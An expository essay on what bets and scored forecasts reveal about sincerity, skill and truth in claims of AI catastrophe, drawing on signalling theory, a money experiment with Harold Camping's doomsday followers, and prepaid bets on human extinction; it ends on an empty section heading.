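# Public bets and forecasting tournaments as costly signals about AI risk

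## What a bet or a scored forecast can signal

Public bets and forecasting tournaments both give people something to lose if their predictions are wrong. Someone who bets on a prediction loses money if it fails. In a tournament, entrants state probabilities, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Both are now part of the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some AI researchers think the chance is large enough to justify slowing the technology down. Critics who doubt these warnings often challenge the people making them to bet money or make a forecast that somebody can check.

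The challenge is persuasive largely because earlier predicted doomsdays never came. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) presents the fear of AI as the latest in a series that includes air war, radioactive fallout, overpopulation and nuclear winter, and likens the effect on believers to that of Christian movements awaiting the Last Judgment. Its author grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should weigh apart from the trend. Matt Ball (2026), in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity*, complained that the people predicting an AI end-time live exactly as they did twenty years ago. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), told the worried to buy put options, contracts that pay out when share prices fall. He wrote that few of them do, perhaps because deep down they don't expect things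 to turn out so badly. The investor Marc Andreessen had earlier asked a different question, "What is the testable hypothesis?", in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023).

These are separate doubts. Ball and Cowen doubt sincerity, that is, whether the worried believe what they say. Andreessen's question is about truth, whether the claim is correct and how anyone would find out. There is also the question of skill, whether a person who gives a probability of catastrophe is any good at giving probabilities. A person can easily have one of these without the others. For example, a devout believer can be sincere about the wrong date, and a cynic who is unworried about AI may forecast superbly. Yet people cite bets as evidence for all three at once. Bryan Caplan, an economist who has made several dozen public bets and won nearly all of them, wrote on Econlib (2013) that bets are a very good way to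 discover what people really think and to figure out who is right. A single bet is much better evidence for one of these than for the other. Each case in the dispute over AI needs to be judged separately on sincerity, skill and truth.

### Spence's condition

A costly signal is an act that reveals a hidden quality because it costs more to people who lack the quality than to people who have it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) sets out the standard model for a labour market. An employer cannot tell the less productive applicants, who are worth 1 to the employer, from the more productive ones, who are worth 2. Anyone can get education, but y units of it cost the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, counting time and strain as well as fees.

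Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants then have no reason to get any amount other than zero or y*. The less productive ones get none if 2 − y* is less than 1, which requires y* to be above 1. The more productive ones get y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which requires y* to be below 2. Between those limits, only the more productive applicants get the education. At y* = 1.5, for instance, a less productive applicant would end up with 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while a more productive one gets 1.25 by studying. The employer learns nothing from the certificate if y* is 0.8, because everybody gets it, or if y* is 2.5, because nobody does.

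An act works as a signal only if it costs one group more than the reward is worth and the other group less. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, however high the fees.

Three details of Spence's model matter for betting. He noted that education may bring returns besides the wage, such as status, and counted these as part of the reward. He also noted that a signal may work for one kind of job and fail for another, because its cost can depend on one ability but not another. Finally, employers in the model eventually find out how good each new worker is, so they correct any mistaken reading of the signal. People watching someone bet on a catastrophe can never inspect the bettor's belief, so they can go on misjudging the bettor's sincerity indefinitely.

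### The price of pretending

In a bet at even odds, each side stakes the same amount, S. A person who gives the event probability p has an expected gain of pS − (1 − p)S, or (2p − 1)S, from betting that it will happen. When p is below one half, this is an expected loss of (1 − 2p)S. With p = 0.2 and S = $100, the expected loss is $60.

This person therefore expects to lose $60 by posing as a believer. But being seen to bet may also bring them attention, standing or support for a cause. If this audience reward is worth more than $60, betting against their own belief pays. A writer with a newsletter or a campaigner with donors could make that much from one well-read announcement. A $1,000 stake raises the expected loss to $600, which is harder to recoup. Posing also costs little for anyone who is almost undecided, since a person with p = 0.45 expects to lose only $10 on the $100 bet.

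A small bet may say little about how firmly someone holds a belief, even when the bettor is honest. In a July 2013 post that appears on the same page as Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Cowen compared small personal bets to sports loyalties and said that people get pride from them, including pride in the act of betting. Econlib's *Kant on Betting* (2014) reprints a passage from the *Critique of Pure Reason* in which Kant called betting the usual touchstone of firm belief. He remarked that a man may happily stake one ducat on his opinion but realize, when asked to stake ten, that he could be wrong.

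### Reading a belief off the odds

Uneven odds allow finer estimates of what a person believes. The break-even probability of a bet that risks an amount a to win an amount b is a/(a + b), the probability at which the expected gain is zero. Risking $10 to win $90 breaks even at 10%. If money is the only motive, someone who takes that bet believes the event is at least 10% likely, but the bet does not distinguish a belief of 10% from one of 95%. Someone who refuses it believes the event is at most 10% likely. Two offers can set both a lower and an upper limit. A person who will risk $10 to win $90 but won't risk $20 to win $80 puts the probability between 10% and 20%.

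Many people who worry about AI do not think catastrophe is the most likely outcome, but even a 10% chance of everyone dying is enormous. Someone with that estimate should refuse an even bet on catastrophe, since accepting would mean an expected loss of $80 on a $100 stake. The refusal shows only that they put the probability below 50%, which they never denied.

An audience reward of R lowers the floor from a/(a + b) to (a − R)/(a + b). In the $10 bet, a reward worth $5 lowers the floor from 10% to 5%. A reward worth $10 lowers it to zero, so the bet is no longer evidence of what the bettor believes.

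### The case for betting in public

Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted prediction markets, made the general case for public bets in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011). When he tried to sell firms on internal markets in which employees forecast sales and completion dates, the firms usually accepted that such forecasts were cheap and more accurate, but still turned him down. A reporter told him that a large media company had dropped a project to record pundits' predictions, supposedly because readers weren't interested. Hanson thought audiences mostly want other things from pundits, such as wit, credentials and a clear position to side with. But people do pretend to care about accuracy, and he hoped to shame them into living up to the pretence. A bet makes both parties define their dispute well enough to settle it later, and the payment leaves a plain record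 of who was right. He wanted the law to stop discouraging such bets, and he wanted it to become shameful to disagree in public and then dodge an offer to bet a respectable sum.

In 2012 the election forecaster Nate Silver, whose model then gave Barack Obama odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, offered one of his critics a bet. The public editor of *The New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, disapproved. Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-author on Marginal Revolution, replied there in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest person, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. This argument includes the cost difference in Spence's condition but leaves out the reward for signalling. A bet that costs a bullshitter $60 on average deters only those who make less than $60 from the bullshit.

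Tabarrok also suggested that a coin toss could decide which side Silver took at the model's odds. That would remove any suspicion that he wanted one candidate to win, but it would be a weak test of his honesty. Suppose Silver had announced 75% for Obama while privately believing 60%. On a contract that pays $100, he would expect to lose $15 by buying the Obama side at $75 and to gain $15 by buying the other side at $25, so before the toss his expected loss would be zero. Letting the critic choose the side is a stricter test, because a critic who suspects exaggeration will bet against it.

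Betting can also improve a claim, whether or not the person making it is sincere. Tabarrok wrote in *Bets and Beliefs* that taxing something reduces its supply, and that people who must agree on terms for a bet think harder and speak more precisely. That seems right, and it may be the best reason to bet.

### Why honest people refuse

The standard objections concern people who decline to bet. Scott Sumner, another economist, gave his reasons for declining on Econlib in December 2024. Small sums don't matter to him, and large sums are also his wife's money. He knows he would pay if he lost, but a stranger might not, so any bet with a stranger is tilted against him. He also dislikes contests, and dislikes paperwork even more. Before the 2024 US election he had written that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning, when as he recalls the betting markets had it at 60% to 65%. At a price of 65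 cents on the dollar, a $100 bet would have had an expected profit of about $15. He didn't bet, because setting up an account was more trouble than that was worth. He had stated a belief and could have bet on it at a favourable price in an open market, yet an observer can infer almost nothing from his refusal about whether he meant it.

Risk aversion is the more respectable excuse for not betting, but a reader's comment on Econlib (2016) argues that people too unsure of a claim to risk a little of their own wealth on it shouldn't use it to support a policy that puts other people's freedom at risk. This is a strong objection to people who profess certainty, but it is much weaker against someone who puts the chance of an event at 10%. That person would lose money on average by betting on the event at even odds, but a policy can still be worthwhile as insurance against something that will probably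 not happen.

Some people also object to the duty to bet. Cowen feared that it would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan quoted the phrase on Econlib and answered that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then won't back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

People also accept bets they don't believe in. Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, pointed out in a post excerpted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* that a bet may hedge some other risk. A farmer who thinks a drought is 10% likely might sensibly buy a bet on drought that breaks even at 15%, because it pays out in the year the harvest fails. Smith himself once made two bets with different people that together could not lose money. Tabarrok accepted the example but replied that most personal bets have no offsetting position elsewhere, which is true of most bets on AI.

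To separate believers from posers, a stake must be large enough to outweigh the audience reward for posing, but not so large that it drives off sincere people who are cautious, married or short of cash. Like the education requirement in Spence's model, which had to lie between 1 and 2, the stake has to fall within a certain range, and that range may not exist for a given pair of people. A hundred dollars is a week's food for a student and a trivial sum for an investor, regardless of what either of them thinks about AI.

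### Scored forecasts

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of the problems with bets. A participant needs no opponent or savings, and answers many questions instead of one. But the tournament needs a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the example of a forecaster who puts 60% on Bashar al-Assad's still being president of Syria at the end of 2016. If he stays, the score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If he goes, it is 0.6², or 0.36. (Their formal definition adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every score and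 leaves the ranking of forecasters unchanged.)

To see that honesty pays, take someone who believes an event is 70% likely and compare the expected scores from different reports:

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected score if the rule used the plain gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster gets the lowest, and so best, expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If the rule used the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it, the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. A forecaster who believes p and reports r has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is the uncertainty in the question, which no report can reduce, and the second is the penalty for misreporting.

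The expected penalty for misreporting gets very small for unlikely events. Reporting 90% when one believes 70% worsens the expected score by 0.04, while reporting 1% when one believes 5% worsens it by only 0.0016. If each point were worth $100, the first lie would cost $4 and the second 16 cents, although the second shrinks the stated risk to a fifth of what the forecaster believes. The rule is still proper, but a 25-cent reward from an audience would outweigh the second penalty, and the probabilities people give for extinction are often in this low range.

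Scores over many questions are much better evidence of skill than of sincerity. The best-known demonstration is a set of tournaments run by a research agency of the US intelligence services from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions about world events. Each year it picked out the top 2% and called them superforecasters. With thousands of entrants, some will come top by luck, but lucky people should fall back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that the superforecasters held their accuracy two years running, across hundreds of questions, which makes luck a poor explanation for their results. Some of their accuracy came from being put in elite teams, since Mellers and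 colleagues also found that forecasters in teams beat those working alone.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project's forecasters predicted events months to a year ahead, and that the factor most closely tied to accuracy was past performance in the same broad domain. A superforecaster is thus a generalist with a proven record on questions about roughly the next year. That record doesn't cover questions like whether AI will wipe out humanity by the end of the century. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one aim of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was to find out whether short-term accuracy is linked to the long-term forecasts people make.

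A bet or scored forecast is weaker evidence that a claim is true than that the forecaster is skilled. If a forecaster with a strong record says 5%, others have a reason to move towards 5%, and the strength of that reason depends on how far the forecaster's skill carries over to the new question. Even the outcome would not settle much about an estimate of the risk of human extinction, because a person who says 10% and a person who says 1% both expect humanity to survive. Sincerity supports a claim less than skill does. Evidence of sincerity helps to rule out posturing, but people can sincerely believe false claims. Some followers of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, who expected the Rapture in May 2011, turned down money payable after that date and seemed entirely sincere.

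## An experiment with money before a predicted doomsday

Family Radio was a network of Christian stations based in Oakland, California. Its president, a retired civil engineer named Harold Camping, answered listeners' questions about the Bible on the air every weekday, and over the years he became convinced that the Bible's numbers held a hidden timetable. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC. In Genesis, God gives seven days' warning of the flood, and a later verse likens a day to a thousand years, so Camping added 7,000 years and arrived at 2011. He used other passages to settle on May 21. He taught that on that day an earthquake would move around the world time zone by time zone while God took the saved up to heaven, an event known as the Rapture. Everyone else would suffer until October 21, when God would destroy the universe.

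CDAMM's *Harold Camping*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, recounts that Camping had earlier expected the end in September 1994 and called himself 99.9% certain. This time he allowed no doubt. The sociologist Charles Sarno (2021), in *May 21st Movement*, guesses that three to five thousand people gave substantial time or money to spreading the message.

Economists can rarely test religious beliefs with money, because nobody can settle who was right. Camping's prophecy was an exception because it set a date in the near future. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) offered his followers money that they could use only if he was wrong. The *Journal of Public Economics* published the article in 2016.

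### Five dollars today or more in four weeks

On two Sundays, May 8 and May 15, the economists set up a table outside the hall where Camping led a Bible study. On the Saturday in between, they did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also believe that Christ will return soon, but they hold that no one can know the date, which made them a good comparison group. The economists paid each participant $5 in cash and gave another $3 to that person's organisation. Participants then chose between a further $5 that day and a larger sum in four weeks, after the predicted doomsday, when believers expected to have no use for money. Bryan Caplan and others have since bet on human extinction using the same exchange of money now for money later.

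The economists used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, a standard way of finding the lowest price a person will accept:

1. The participant looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with sums from $1 to $500, and circled every sum he or she would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. Anyone who wanted none of them circled "I prefer $5 today." The smallest circled sum was the participant's cutoff.
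2. A researcher tossed either one coin or four to decide whether the choice would count. It counted only if every coin came up heads, a chance of 50% with one coin and about 6% with four.
3. If the choice counted, a researcher drew a ball from a bag. A participant who had circled the sum on the ball got a check for that amount, dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise the participant got a $5 check dated that day.

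Participants do best by circling their true cutoff, because the ball sets the size of the later payment and the cutoff only determines whether they take it. Suppose someone values any later sum at half its face value, so $10 in four weeks is worth $5 to her today. If she circles $100 and the ball shows $50, she gets $5 today and misses a later payment worth $25 to her. If she circles $6 and the ball shows $7, she gets a later payment worth $3.50 to her instead of $5 today.

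The cutoff also shows how strongly a person believes the prophecy. Followers thought money would be useless after May 21, whether they were in heaven or still on earth, so a later payment was worth something to them only if Camping was wrong. Let p be the probability a participant assigns to the world carrying on. Ignoring impatience and risk aversion, v dollars later are worth pv dollars today, so the cutoff is the value of v at which pv equals 5. Someone who is 80% sure of the prophecy has a p of 0.2 and a cutoff of $25. The cutoff is $10 for someone who is 50% sure and $500, the largest sum on the balls, for someone who is 99% sure.

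### The choices

The economists surveyed 27 people at the Bible study and excluded four: a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment, and two observers who did not belong to the group. Of the remaining 23 followers, 22 refused every delayed payment up to $500, and the other would have waited for $200. The smallest sum the 29 Adventists would wait for had a median of $7 and an average of about $20, which is typical of impatience in laboratory studies.

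Augenblick and colleagues used the Adventists' choices to correct for impatience. If $7 in four weeks is worth $5 today, then $500 in four weeks is worth about $357 today to a person who is sure the world will still be there. Someone who prefers $5 today must therefore put the chance of the world surviving at no more than 5/357, or 1.4%, and the chance of the prophecy being true at 98.6% or more. By the same arithmetic, even the follower who would have waited for $200 put the prophecy's chance at about 96.5%. The true figures may be higher, since research ethics rules barred prizes large enough to seem coercive, and the experiment could not test whether these people would have turned down a sum like $5 million.

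The economists used the coins to test a theory about faith. In their model, which borrows from Pascal's wager, people choose what to believe, and only complete belief earns salvation. A person either believes fully and saves nothing for after the predicted doomsday, or keeps their original estimate. Full belief costs more when the chance of a real payment rises from 6% to 50%, so some waverers should give it up. The economists found no significant difference between the two groups. Perhaps none of the followers was wavering, or perhaps faith adjusts too slowly for a coin toss to affect it. With only 23 people split between two conditions, a modest effect would also have been hard to detect.

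The coins also changed how much money a person would lose by pretending to believe. Someone willing to wait for any sum above $5 could expect $79 on average if the choice counted. A secret sceptic who refused everything to look devout would then give up about $74, ignoring the wait. Including the chance that the choice wouldn't count, the expected loss was roughly $37 with one coin and less than $5 with four. Refusal in the four-coin group is weak evidence of sincerity because pretending cost so little. The one-coin group refused just as firmly, which is more convincing because its members had more to lose.

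### Who was watching

The experiment made it expensive to feign belief and also removed most of the social reward for doing so. Participants chose in private, and the economists collected no names and promised not to publish anyone's answers. A follower who turned down $500 gained no standing in the congregation if nobody there heard about it. That makes these choices better evidence of sincerity than a public bet of the same size. Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) took the finding to show that such groups "really mean it".

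Followers believed that God could see what they circled. For NPR's *Is The End Nigh?* (2011), the reporter Barbara Bradley Hagerty asked a dozen of them about their plans for May 22, and all of them said that even considering the possibility of being here that day would offend God. A follower who privately gave the prediction, say, a 70% chance of being right might have refused the $500 because accepting it meant planning for a day that God had ruled out, and the money mattered far less than losing heaven. The 98.6% figure is therefore doubtful as a measure of probability, though a person who turns down money for fear of offending God is unlikely to be a fraud.

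Distrust of the researchers is a less likely explanation. A follower who refused $500 only out of distrust would have had to put the chance of being paid below 1.4%. Yet the typical Adventist, given the same promise by the same researchers, would wait four weeks for an extra $2.

Selection is harder to rule out. About half of those approached declined after reading the consent form. Some said the exercise felt like gambling or like working on the Sabbath. The economists inferred that the strictest believers had stayed away, which may be right, but doubters could have stayed away too. The participants had also come to hear Camping in person, so they don't represent everyone around him. Fewer than a quarter of the paid staff at headquarters accepted his theology or attended his Bible study, according to Sarno. The Los Angeles Times' *Harold Camping is at the heart of a mediapocalypse* reports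 that the staff got a paid day off the day before the predicted Rapture, and that some of them chuckled because the money wouldn't arrive until June.

### Before and after May 21

Outside the experiment, some followers gave up far more than $500. Joel and Adrienne Martinez told NPR that they had left their jobs in New York to spend their remaining time with their baby daughter, and had budgeted to have nothing left on May 21. Their second child was due in June. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker, spent almost $150,000 of his savings on advertisements, according to GOOD's *I Don't Understand How Rapture Believers Are Taking It*. In Religion Dispatches' *A Year After the Non-Apocalypse*, a reporter who followed about a dozen believers describes an engineer who spent well over half a million dollars of retirement savings on newspaper advertisements and a custom-painted RV. Camping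 had advised people not to do anything rash. Estimates of his network's spending range from $5 million to more than $100 million, and both figures seem to come from his unbelieving producer, Matt Tuter.

Sums like these are hard to explain as showing off. But the advertisements are less clear evidence of certainty than the Martinezes' empty bank account, because believers also felt a duty to warn others. Someone who thought the date was only likely could still have had good reason to pay for a billboard.

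When nothing happened, the followers on one message board began revising the date. Augenblick and colleagues collected all 1,538 posts from the month before and the month after. Two hours after the predicted start, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay moving the Rapture to midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that daylight saving time might allow another hour. The revisions continued until May 23, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place and that the physical end would still come in October. Four days before the Rapture was due, Skepticblog's *Apocalypse Redux* (2011) had listed spiritual fulfilment among the usual excuses for failed prophecies.

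Believers reacted differently when the prediction failed. One young engineer had told the Religion Dispatches reporter that May 21 wasn't a prediction, because a prediction can fail. Afterwards he maintained that he had never claimed to be certain, and he seemed surprised when the reporter read him his own words. A father of three apologised on Facebook to the friends he had tried to convert, started to believe again as October approached, and then decided he had been in a cult. In March 2012, Camping publicly repented of setting dates. Chris McCann, who had taught alongside him, kept choosing new ones and by 2021 was predicting 2033.

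Accounts of Camping's failed 2011 prediction often rely on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a flying-saucer group whose members supposedly began to recruit after their prophecy failed. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, reports that the group's leader recanted and the group dissolved. There is no good reason to expect that failure generally makes believers more fervent, and it drove some of them out of Camping's movement.

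### Doomsday without a date

The Adventists' answers are at least as useful for thinking about AI. Their church grew out of the preacher William Miller's failed prediction that Christ would return in 1844. Adventists stopped setting dates but still expected him soon. *The Persistence of Urgent Apocalypticism Within a Denominationalizing Sect* (Lawson, 2018) describes how American Adventists have since grown in number, become more established and prospered. Those in the experiment gave an average probability of about 40% to Judgment Day coming in their lifetimes, yet their median cutoff was $7, much like other people's.

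These answers are consistent. If someone spreads a 40% chance evenly over forty years, less than a tenth of a percent falls in the next four weeks, which should add about half a cent to a $7 cutoff. A forty-year wait would not reveal the belief clearly either. A 40% chance that the payment will be worthless raises the sum a person needs by two-thirds, but so does an annual discount rate about 1.3 percentage points higher, and an observer couldn't tell which was the cause. Beliefs like this are common. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), 41% of American adults said that the Rapture definitely or probably exists, and most of them presumably still save for retirement.

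By the same arithmetic, someone who sees a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years should ask for about one cent more than an otherwise identical person who sees no risk. This partly answers Matt Ball's complaint that people who predict an AI end-time live as they always have, because most such beliefs imply living as usual over weeks or months. The complaint has more force against someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe within three years and still pays into a pension, but people who only say "within my lifetime" mostly can't be caught out like this. Living as usual doesn't show that the worry is sincere either, since someone pretending to worry would do the same.

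### Camping's followers and AI forecasters

Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* sets "AI doomers" beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. The experiment supports a narrower point: people who give up a career or their savings out of fear of AI may be entirely sincere and still be wrong. Being clever is not much protection against this. Engineers were overrepresented among Camping's followers, and the Religion Dispatches reporter found their arguments so intricate that they were impossible to summarise and very hard to refute. A long chain of reasoning about AI may likewise be impressive and still be wrong.

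The experiment can't show how often people are wrong about beliefs they give up money for. The economists picked this group because it held an extraordinary belief about a date a few weeks away, and one such case shows only that people can be sincere and wrong.

Most warnings about AI also take a different form from Camping's prediction. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if they build it without better ways of aligning it with human aims, and he wrote that "most people could die" if that happens. His warning is conditional and undated, and it describes these deaths as possible rather than certain. Camping's followers rejected that kind of uncertainty, and the young engineer told the reporter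 that even 99.9% would not be certain enough.

The grounds differ as well. Camping relied on a disputed reading of scripture, and nothing observable before May 21 would have counted against his prediction. The case for worrying about AI depends partly on claims that people can check in advance, such as whether AI systems can speed up AI research. Axios reports large advances in that ability within a year. These advances don't prove that catastrophe will follow, but a stall in progress would have counted against the warnings.

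Testable claims are useful only if the people who make them respond to the results. Augenblick and colleagues compared the followers' revisions with the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science, in which researchers protect their central claims by giving up secondary ones when predictions fail. A forecaster who moves an AI catastrophe from 2027 to 2030 may be learning from evidence, or may be protecting a central claim, as the message board did with daylight saving time. To tell which, it helps to know whether the forecaster said beforehand what would count against the claim, and whether the forecaster's overall probability falls when the expected signs fail to appear.

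## Prepaid bets on human extinction

An ordinary bet on human extinction is no use to the person predicting it, because extinction leaves nobody to pay or collect. In a prepaid bet, the doubter pays at the start, and the person predicting extinction repays a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity is still around. *Betting on bad futures*, an early discussion of the idea, describes a bet between Alice, who expects the world to end, and Bob, who doesn't. Alice gets her winnings in advance, and if the world doesn't end, she repays Bob with interest plus a penalty. The post mentions several people who feared that the world would end later that year, apparently because of a film, but had so far refused to bet.

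Augenblick and colleagues offered Camping's followers a similar exchange of money now for money later, but the researchers owed the later payment. In a bet on AI, the worried party owes it and has to come up with the money years after spending what the doubter paid. The AI bets are also public, so both sides may benefit from being seen making them.

### The terms

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI not aligned with human aims ends the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan published the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, or if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI they control. An AI could therefore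 overthrow every government and kill most people, and Yudkowsky would still owe the $200. Most warnings about AI catastrophe cover far more outcomes than the bet does.

Yudkowsky explained his reason for betting in a comment under the Econlib copy of Caplan's post. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat the champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not become president. Caplan, meanwhile, kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky thought he might exploit this pattern by getting Caplan to bet on the world's survival, and the terms required Caplan to say so in his announcement. The bet is therefore weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed about 2030. He added that it did not necessarily represent a strong view on his part, though people might draw conclusions from his feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could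 reasonably ask for.

The next bet was for much more money. Grilo (2024) announced in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he had paid 10,000 euros to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. If Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay 20,000 euros plus inflation in January 2028 to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. Colbourn told him that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

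Colbourn made a similar arrangement the following year with a forum user called bruce. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes the terms. Bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion biological humans were alive on each date. Colbourn therefore does not have to pay after a catastrophe that leaves a billion or fewer survivors, which the 2017 terms would have counted as survival. The first instalment fell due in July 2026, when more than eight billion people were alive.

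Colbourn's third agreement was with Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reported that he had paid Colbourn $250 and would get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by January 1, 2030. He wrote that nobody else had tried to make such a bet with him since 2017. Colbourn, however, had told Grilo in 2024 that he had already tried and failed to interest Caplan in one. A count of completed bets would not have included that offer.

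### The break-even probability

To see what these terms imply about belief, suppose the doubter pays $1 now and the worried party repays k dollars after T years if humanity survives, with both amounts in today's prices. Let r be the real interest rate (the yearly return on savings after inflation) and p the probability the worried party gives to extinction before the repayment date.

A debt of k dollars due in T years costs k/(1 + r)^T today, because that sum would grow to k by the time it was due. The worried party has to pay only if humanity survives, which has probability 1 − p. The expected gain from taking the bet is therefore

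1 − (1 − p) × k/(1 + r)^T.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T/k.

In the 2017 bet, k is 2 and T is 13. At a real interest rate of 2%, a dollar grows to $1.29 in 13 years, so the break-even probability is 1 − 1.29/2, or about 35%. Grilo used a rate of 5%, roughly the historical return on shares, for his own 3.67-year bet. A euro would grow to €1.20 in that time, which gives a break-even probability of about 40%.

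| Agreement | Paid up front | Repaid if humanity survives | Break-even at r = 2% | Break-even at r = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in 2028 | 46% | 40% |
| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $7,500 by 2028 | 38% | 33% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | 46–47% | 39–42% |

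The figures for the 2025 agreement assume the same risk each year, because its two instalments depend on survival to different dates.

The 2017 bet is very sensitive to the interest rate. Someone who could earn 5% after inflation could expect to profit from Yudkowsky's side while believing that extinction by 2030 was only 6% likely. At about 5.5%, the break-even probability falls to zero, because $100 would grow to $200 anyway. When Caplan announced the bet, he said he saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and he thought higher rates were far more likely than doomsday. The later bets run for under four years, so interest matters less, and someone betting on extinction must think it more likely to expect a profit.

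These probabilities are also valid only if the worried party intends to repay, because someone who plans to keep the money profits at any value of p.

The doubter's willingness to bet is similarly ambiguous. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised transfer, on average, for the bet to be worthwhile. He could therefore tolerate a 40% chance of getting nothing, whether because everyone was dead or because Colbourn failed to pay. Since he considered extinction almost impossible, he was judging Colbourn's reliability. Someone who saw a 30% risk of extinction and trusted Colbourn completely could have accepted the same terms.

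### A loan with an unusual name

When Caplan announced his bet with Yudkowsky, Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. He granted that having two prominent thinkers go on record might be worthwhile in itself, but otherwise saw the bet as just a loan.

*Loans are bets on doom* compares these bets to loans. A doubter who pays $100 today for $200 in ten years is lending at about 7.2% a year, with all the interest due at the end. Some lenders offer balloon loans on similar terms, usually secured on land. By the same calculation, Yudkowsky borrowed at 5.5% a year after inflation, and Colbourn borrowed at about 21% from Grilo and at least 19% in his 2026 bet with Caplan.

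Suppose the worried party could instead borrow $1 from a bank at a real interest rate of b. If humanity survives, the loan costs (1 + b)^T and the bet costs k. If everyone dies, neither costs anything. The bet is therefore the better deal only when k is less than (1 + b)^T, regardless of the probability p that the worried party assigns to extinction.

The bets are hard to interpret because accepting one is at least as informative about a person's access to credit as about their beliefs. A homeowner who gave extinction a 60% chance but could borrow at 4% after inflation should have refused Grilo's terms, since they would have repaid a bank about 11,500 euros instead of 20,000. A person with no fear of AI who needed money urgently, and whose only other lender charged 30%, should have accepted the terms, since they would have repaid that lender about 26,200 euros.

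Readers of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* told Colbourn he could have borrowed the money instead. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI policy, called it a bad bet because Colbourn could have taken out a loan of 10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid perhaps 15,000 four years later. He said the right comparison was the market for four-year personal loans. Another reader, Jason, had suggested borrowing against a house.

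Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him. He owned property and other assets, but his income was small and irregular, and he had already failed to get a mortgage. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, though the rate might rise above 15%. At 10%, a debt of 10,000 euros would reach about 14,200 by January 2028, and at 15% about 16,700. Both are well below the 20,000 euros plus inflation that he promised Grilo, so his reply doesn't show that the bet was his cheapest option. A crypto loan does carry another risk, however, because the lender can seize the collateral if its price falls.

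Grilo had a better reply, which was that anyone who wants to borrow because they expect doom should use up cheap credit first, then turn to bets once further loans become as expensive as betting. On this view, turning down a worthwhile bet because a bank offers better terms makes sense only for someone who then borrows from the bank. The bet becomes informative again when an observer knows that the person has already borrowed as much as possible elsewhere, but observers rarely know this.

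### Should the worried be deep in debt?

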